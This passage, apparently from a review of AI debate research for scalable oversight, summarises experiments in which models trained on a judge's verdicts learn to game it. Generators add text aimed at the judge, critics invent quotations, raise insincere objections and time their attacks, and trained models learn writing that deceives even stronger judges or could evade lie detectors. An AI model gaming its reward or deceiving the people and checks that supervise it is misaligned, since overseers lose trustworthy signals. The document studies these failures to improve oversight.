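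It is also unclear how anyone would know what a debater believes at the time of judging. Developers could ask the model the question in several wordings before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. This takes little compute, and it may work while the answer has no consequences. But once the answer affects the reward, training could teach the model to report whichever belief helps it win. Asking a copy saved before training would avoid that problem, but the trained model might no longer hold the same belief.

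Another option is to look for signs of insincerity in the model's internal activity. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They trained a detector on truthful and deceptive responses, then used it to choose which responses needed a more reliable (simulated) labeller. The method worked best with large models and a detector that caught nearly every lie. False alarms could rise to impractical levels when the detector's training examples differed from the responses it had to check.

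Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector only for labelling, because models trained directly against such a detector can learn to evade it. A detector trained on lies also may not respond to a debater defending an assigned side as it does to a lie, because the debater is following instructions.

The proposal remains untested, because neither of Carro and colleagues' studies combined human judges with debaters whose beliefs had been measured. A test would need questions with known answers, including many that the model gets wrong. Researchers could tell some judges nothing, give others the general warning and tell a third group which side the model believes. A fourth group could receive randomly chosen labels, to show how far judges follow a label instead of the arguments. Accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong would matter most, because judges could improve on the other questions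 just by copying the model.

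## What debaters learn when trained on a judge's verdicts

The first attempt to train language models as debaters for oversight, in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

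During training, the model wrote two speeches for the same assigned answer, and the debate continued separately from each one. Each speech was scored by the judge's final confidence in that answer, and training made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech. The researchers did this for both answers to every question, so half the speeches defended a wrong answer. Because both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, neither had an advantage over the other from the judge's preference for that answer or the model's belief in it.

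The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the trained model debated each other than when two copies of the earlier version did, so training helped the correct side more, although the reward never depended on which answer was correct. Training also made consultants more persuasive, raising their win rate from 36% to about half, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

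After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants quoted less, although that change was barely significant. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o. Across stages of training, debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned what convinced one particular judge.

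Rebuttals contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right after 77% of debates, and after 75% of comparisons in which it read two consultants' cases side by side, each written without seeing the other. It was as accurate after debates with a single round, which left no chance to reply, as after those with two.

### A critic paid to object

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one model solved mathematics problems and criticised its own solutions. Only the critic was assigned a position. The solver, which the paper calls the generator, could give any answer.

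The players were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The generator's reward was r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − r, so every vote against the solution raised the critic's reward, even when the solution was right. In an article accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney, who has to argue a case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they intend to use only the generator's first answer.

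The researchers compared this arrangement with two others. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, to show roughly how well the model could do with accurate rewards.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

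(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the answer-key peak comes from a single training run. If that peak had been one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was really higher than the judge-only peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

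The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training when there was a critic. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that has to be stopped at that point is of limited use. Debate reached its peak more slowly because only half of each batch trained the generator and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

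### The judge's correlation with the truth

To find out whether the generator was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 solutions, of which 70 are right at both stages:

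| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The generator solves no more problems than before, but its reward rises by 0.20 because the judge now accepts most of its mistakes. This is visible in the falling MCC, but the reward alone would suggest that the generator had improved.

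In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when there was a critic. Without a critic, the generator learned to add text that was aimed at the judge and did not help solve the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts but did not develop these habits, and the judge continued to check solutions step by step.

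The researchers don't know exactly why debate kept the judge's performance stable, but they did find a reason why judge hacking spreads easily. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained with an answer key earned much less reward on new problems than on familiar ones. This gap was much smaller for the model trained by the judge alone. Skill at convincing a judge may generalise better than skill at mathematics, because the judge's weaknesses are similar on every problem while the mathematics differs.

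### How the reward overrode the critic's instructions

The critic's default prompt described it as an honest broker whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. Under a second version of the prompt, the critic was supposed to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was right.

Under both prompts, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training, because even a weak objection can earn more reward than a concession. Suppose a solution is right and all eight of the judge's votes go to the generator if the critic concedes. Conceding then earns the critic nothing, but a quibble about the wording of the problem that changes one vote earns it 0.125. Training therefore makes weak objections more common. Kenton and colleagues found that quibbles occasionally earned part of the reward this way but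 rarely won a majority of the votes.

Here the reward determined which side a model argued, even for a critic whose prompt allowed it to agree, whereas in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment the prompt assigned the sides.

In two debates from late in training, the critic was right once and wrong once. In the first, the generator calculated a lower limit for the sum of three numbers and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic pointed out that it could not, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer. In the second, the generator correctly found that x could be 64 or 1/4. The critic wrongly said that the generator had mishandled a special case, and the judge accepted the answer after checking.

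A true objection can also support the wrong verdict. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step sometimes reaches the right answer. A judge that learns of the fault then has to solve the problem to know whether the answer is correct. This is harder than confirming a mistake, which is all a judge has to do in the original proposal for debate.

In another test, training led the generator to ignore a dishonest instruction, just as it had led the critic to ignore an honest one, because disobeying earned more reward in each case. The researchers told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It did so at first but stopped after about a fifth of training, and it eventually reached a peak accuracy similar to that of a normally prompted generator. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

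The critic's habits may also affect the model after training, because the critic and the generator share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Discarding the critic's messages doesn't remove what the model learned by writing them. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for exploiting its supervision may start to behave badly in other situations. That concern applies to the critic as well. The researchers leave tests of behaviour such as deception to future work.

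### Word limits

Debate worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. A generator that loses whatever it writes gets no useful training signal. That would explain why it stopped improving, but not why it got worse.

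Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward for any that went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the game.

The limits also have a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debate training with current models probably produces judge hacking unless something restricts the players. The generator's stable accuracy therefore comes from debate combined with a restriction that they had to find by trial and error. To find such a limit for a task without an answer key, developers would need another way to notice that the critic was winning unfairly.

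### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers also tested a judge that was much less able to solve the problems itself. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

The critic relied mainly on false accusations with this judge. It invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Its valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. This judge's correlation with the truth was less stable than the stronger judge's, but more stable than it was without a critic.

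Letting the generator reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. In one debate, the generator solved a pair of equations correctly, and the critic vaguely urged the judge to look closely at a calculation. The generator replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it established, and the judge accepted the solution. With this third turn, the generator nearly matched the accuracy it had reached under the stronger judge, but the turn made no difference when the judge was already reliable.

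The generator also became more aggressive in its replies, using capital letters and making accusations of its own. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative sign that more turns help, and say that neither the critiques nor the replies were what they had hoped for.

### Paying the critic for correct verdicts

An alternative is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, which gives the critic a reason to support correct solutions and attack incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues tried this on a fixed set of solutions, using the answer key to calculate the reward, but the critic improved only slowly.

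The critic struggled mainly because it couldn't get the judge to agree, not because it lacked mathematical ability. When the researchers rewarded the critic for its own classification of each solution, it learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. The judge may also have been right about most solutions already, which would leave the critic little to gain.

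This result means that a critic may fail to change a verdict even when it knows the truth and has every incentive to tell it. The method also requires known correct answers, which the developer could use to train the generator directly.

### Spurious objections in a similar experiment

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by another group that had a similar design but less encouraging results for the judge. The players were copies of a Qwen model, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems also came from competition mathematics, but the Qwen model could already solve most of them before training, so the researchers limited how much it could write.

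The solver's accuracy rose, and with the weak judge it rose more when there was a critic than when there wasn't. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree at first and attack in its last message, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this change but did not prevent it. Each arrangement had only one training run, so the accuracy gains are tentative.

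A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as J stays positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of solutions are right and that the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct only 36.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. But J is still +0.25 (0.30 − 0.05), so training continues to favour right answers. A judge this harsh could therefore be useful for training a solver even if it were useless for checking the solver's answers.

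The researchers blame the game's rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no incentive to be honest and spoke last. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic also always gained from a rejection and had no incentive to be honest, and in the two-turn version it also spoke last. That experiment's better result could be due to either its more capable judge or the word limit on its critic.

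### Selection in place of training

Training runs are expensive, and they are hard to interpret because both players change at once. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each player submitted the best of several attempts.

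Suppose the N attempts are ranked from the worst (1) to the best (N), according to how well they persuade the judge. If a player draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the best, the probability that it submits the attempt with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below k. With 50 attempts, the top-ranked attempt has a 2% chance of being submitted when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Increasing n therefore imitates stronger training, and the researchers can increase it separately for the critic and the solver.

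They applied this method to programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs written for a computer to check. On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly reduced accuracy without a critic. Adding a critic reversed this. Allowing a reply improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but reduced it on the proofs.

Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no difference on average. The prompts did not allow the critic to concede, so it attacked correct and incorrect solutions alike. If this also holds in training, most of the benefit comes from having an opponent, and training that opponent to win adds little benefit while teaching it new ways to mislead the judge.

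Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic too. The two results may be compatible. A generator that trains for thousands of steps can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas a solver that picks the best of ten attempts has little chance to. Arcadia Alignment notes that selection can't reproduce tricks that a model learns on one question and uses on others. It also calls its result inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger.

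One of the published critiques shows how selection can favour a persuasive mistake. The program being critiqued had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, it answered 6. One critic also got 6 and found no fault in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

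The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour and the second returns to the centre. From there, the walk is equally likely to reach the other neighbour or to spend two steps revisiting the first and coming back, so it needs three more steps on average. The program was wrong, and the second critic led the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation. Arcadia Alignment presents this critique as a successful counterexample. The judge evidently responded to a specific figure without checking it, and a reward based on its verdict would have encouraged the critic to produce more figures like it.

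### Plausible answers and stronger judges

Several other 2026 experiments trained models on judges' verdicts without a debate. They help to show what a critic has to prevent.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and learn from the verdicts. The required format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judge models from other developers also accepted wrong answers. Even when three different models all had to approve an answer, they approved 55% of the wrong ones.

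Zhou argues that a judge who sees an answer without a reference solution rates how plausible it looks. Asking the judge to recompute the problem did not help much, as the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the answer it was judging. Such a judge approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, and debate is meant for problems it can't.

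The model's low accuracy made the problem worse, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the gap could reach 80 percentage points, and it reached 74. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was about 9 points.

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the difference in ability is what matters, using two small models and judges that were mostly at least as large. The table shows the smaller model's results after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family:

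| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges were harder to fool, but training did not measurably raise accuracy under any of them. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. In two planned comparisons, the model with the larger disadvantage relative to its judge fooled that judge sooner, which contradicts the idea that the gap determines how soon a judge is fooled. Wang concludes that the judge's own accuracy affects how far the hacking goes, but tested too few combinations of models to rule out an effect of the gap. Even training with an answer key did not clearly improve the smaller model, so the judge isn't the only reason its accuracy failed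 to rise.

Judges that reason before giving a score can also be exploited. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general requests that have no single correct answer. They trained smaller judges to imitate a large model, which served as the standard of quality. Models trained with judges that did not reason soon earned high rewards from those judges but low scores from the large model. Models trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both.

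The high scores were misleading because the models had learned a general way of writing responses that deceived judges, including the large one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a judge the Llama model had never trained against.

This result makes it harder to extend debate to tasks without answer keys. Kenton and colleagues suggest checking the results on such tasks with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, such a check would have indicated success. A critic might have exposed the deception, but none of their training runs included one.

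### Beliefs that nobody measured

All the debate experiments in this section used questions with checkable answers, so they don't show how training would affect arguments about the moral dilemmas in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

None of the experiments measured what the debaters believed, either. A trained critic that attacks a correct solution may believe the solution is wrong, or may object despite believing it is right, and an answer key can't show which. The disappearance of concessions is also ambiguous, because the critic may have changed its opinion or just stopped reporting it. It is therefore unknown whether training reduces or increases the advantage that models had when they defended their measured positions.

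To test whether training teaches a model to argue as well for positions it rejects as for those it holds, researchers could save copies of the model at several stages of training. Before each critique, they would ask the copy several times, in a neutral prompt with no debate, whether the solution was right. An objection would count as sincere if the copy had mostly answered that the solution was wrong. Researchers could then compare how many votes the critic won with sincere and insincere objections. They would have to do this separately for right and wrong solutions, since a sincere objection is more likely to be true. The model would have learned to argue equally well for both if insincere objections won few votes early in training but as many as sincere ones later.
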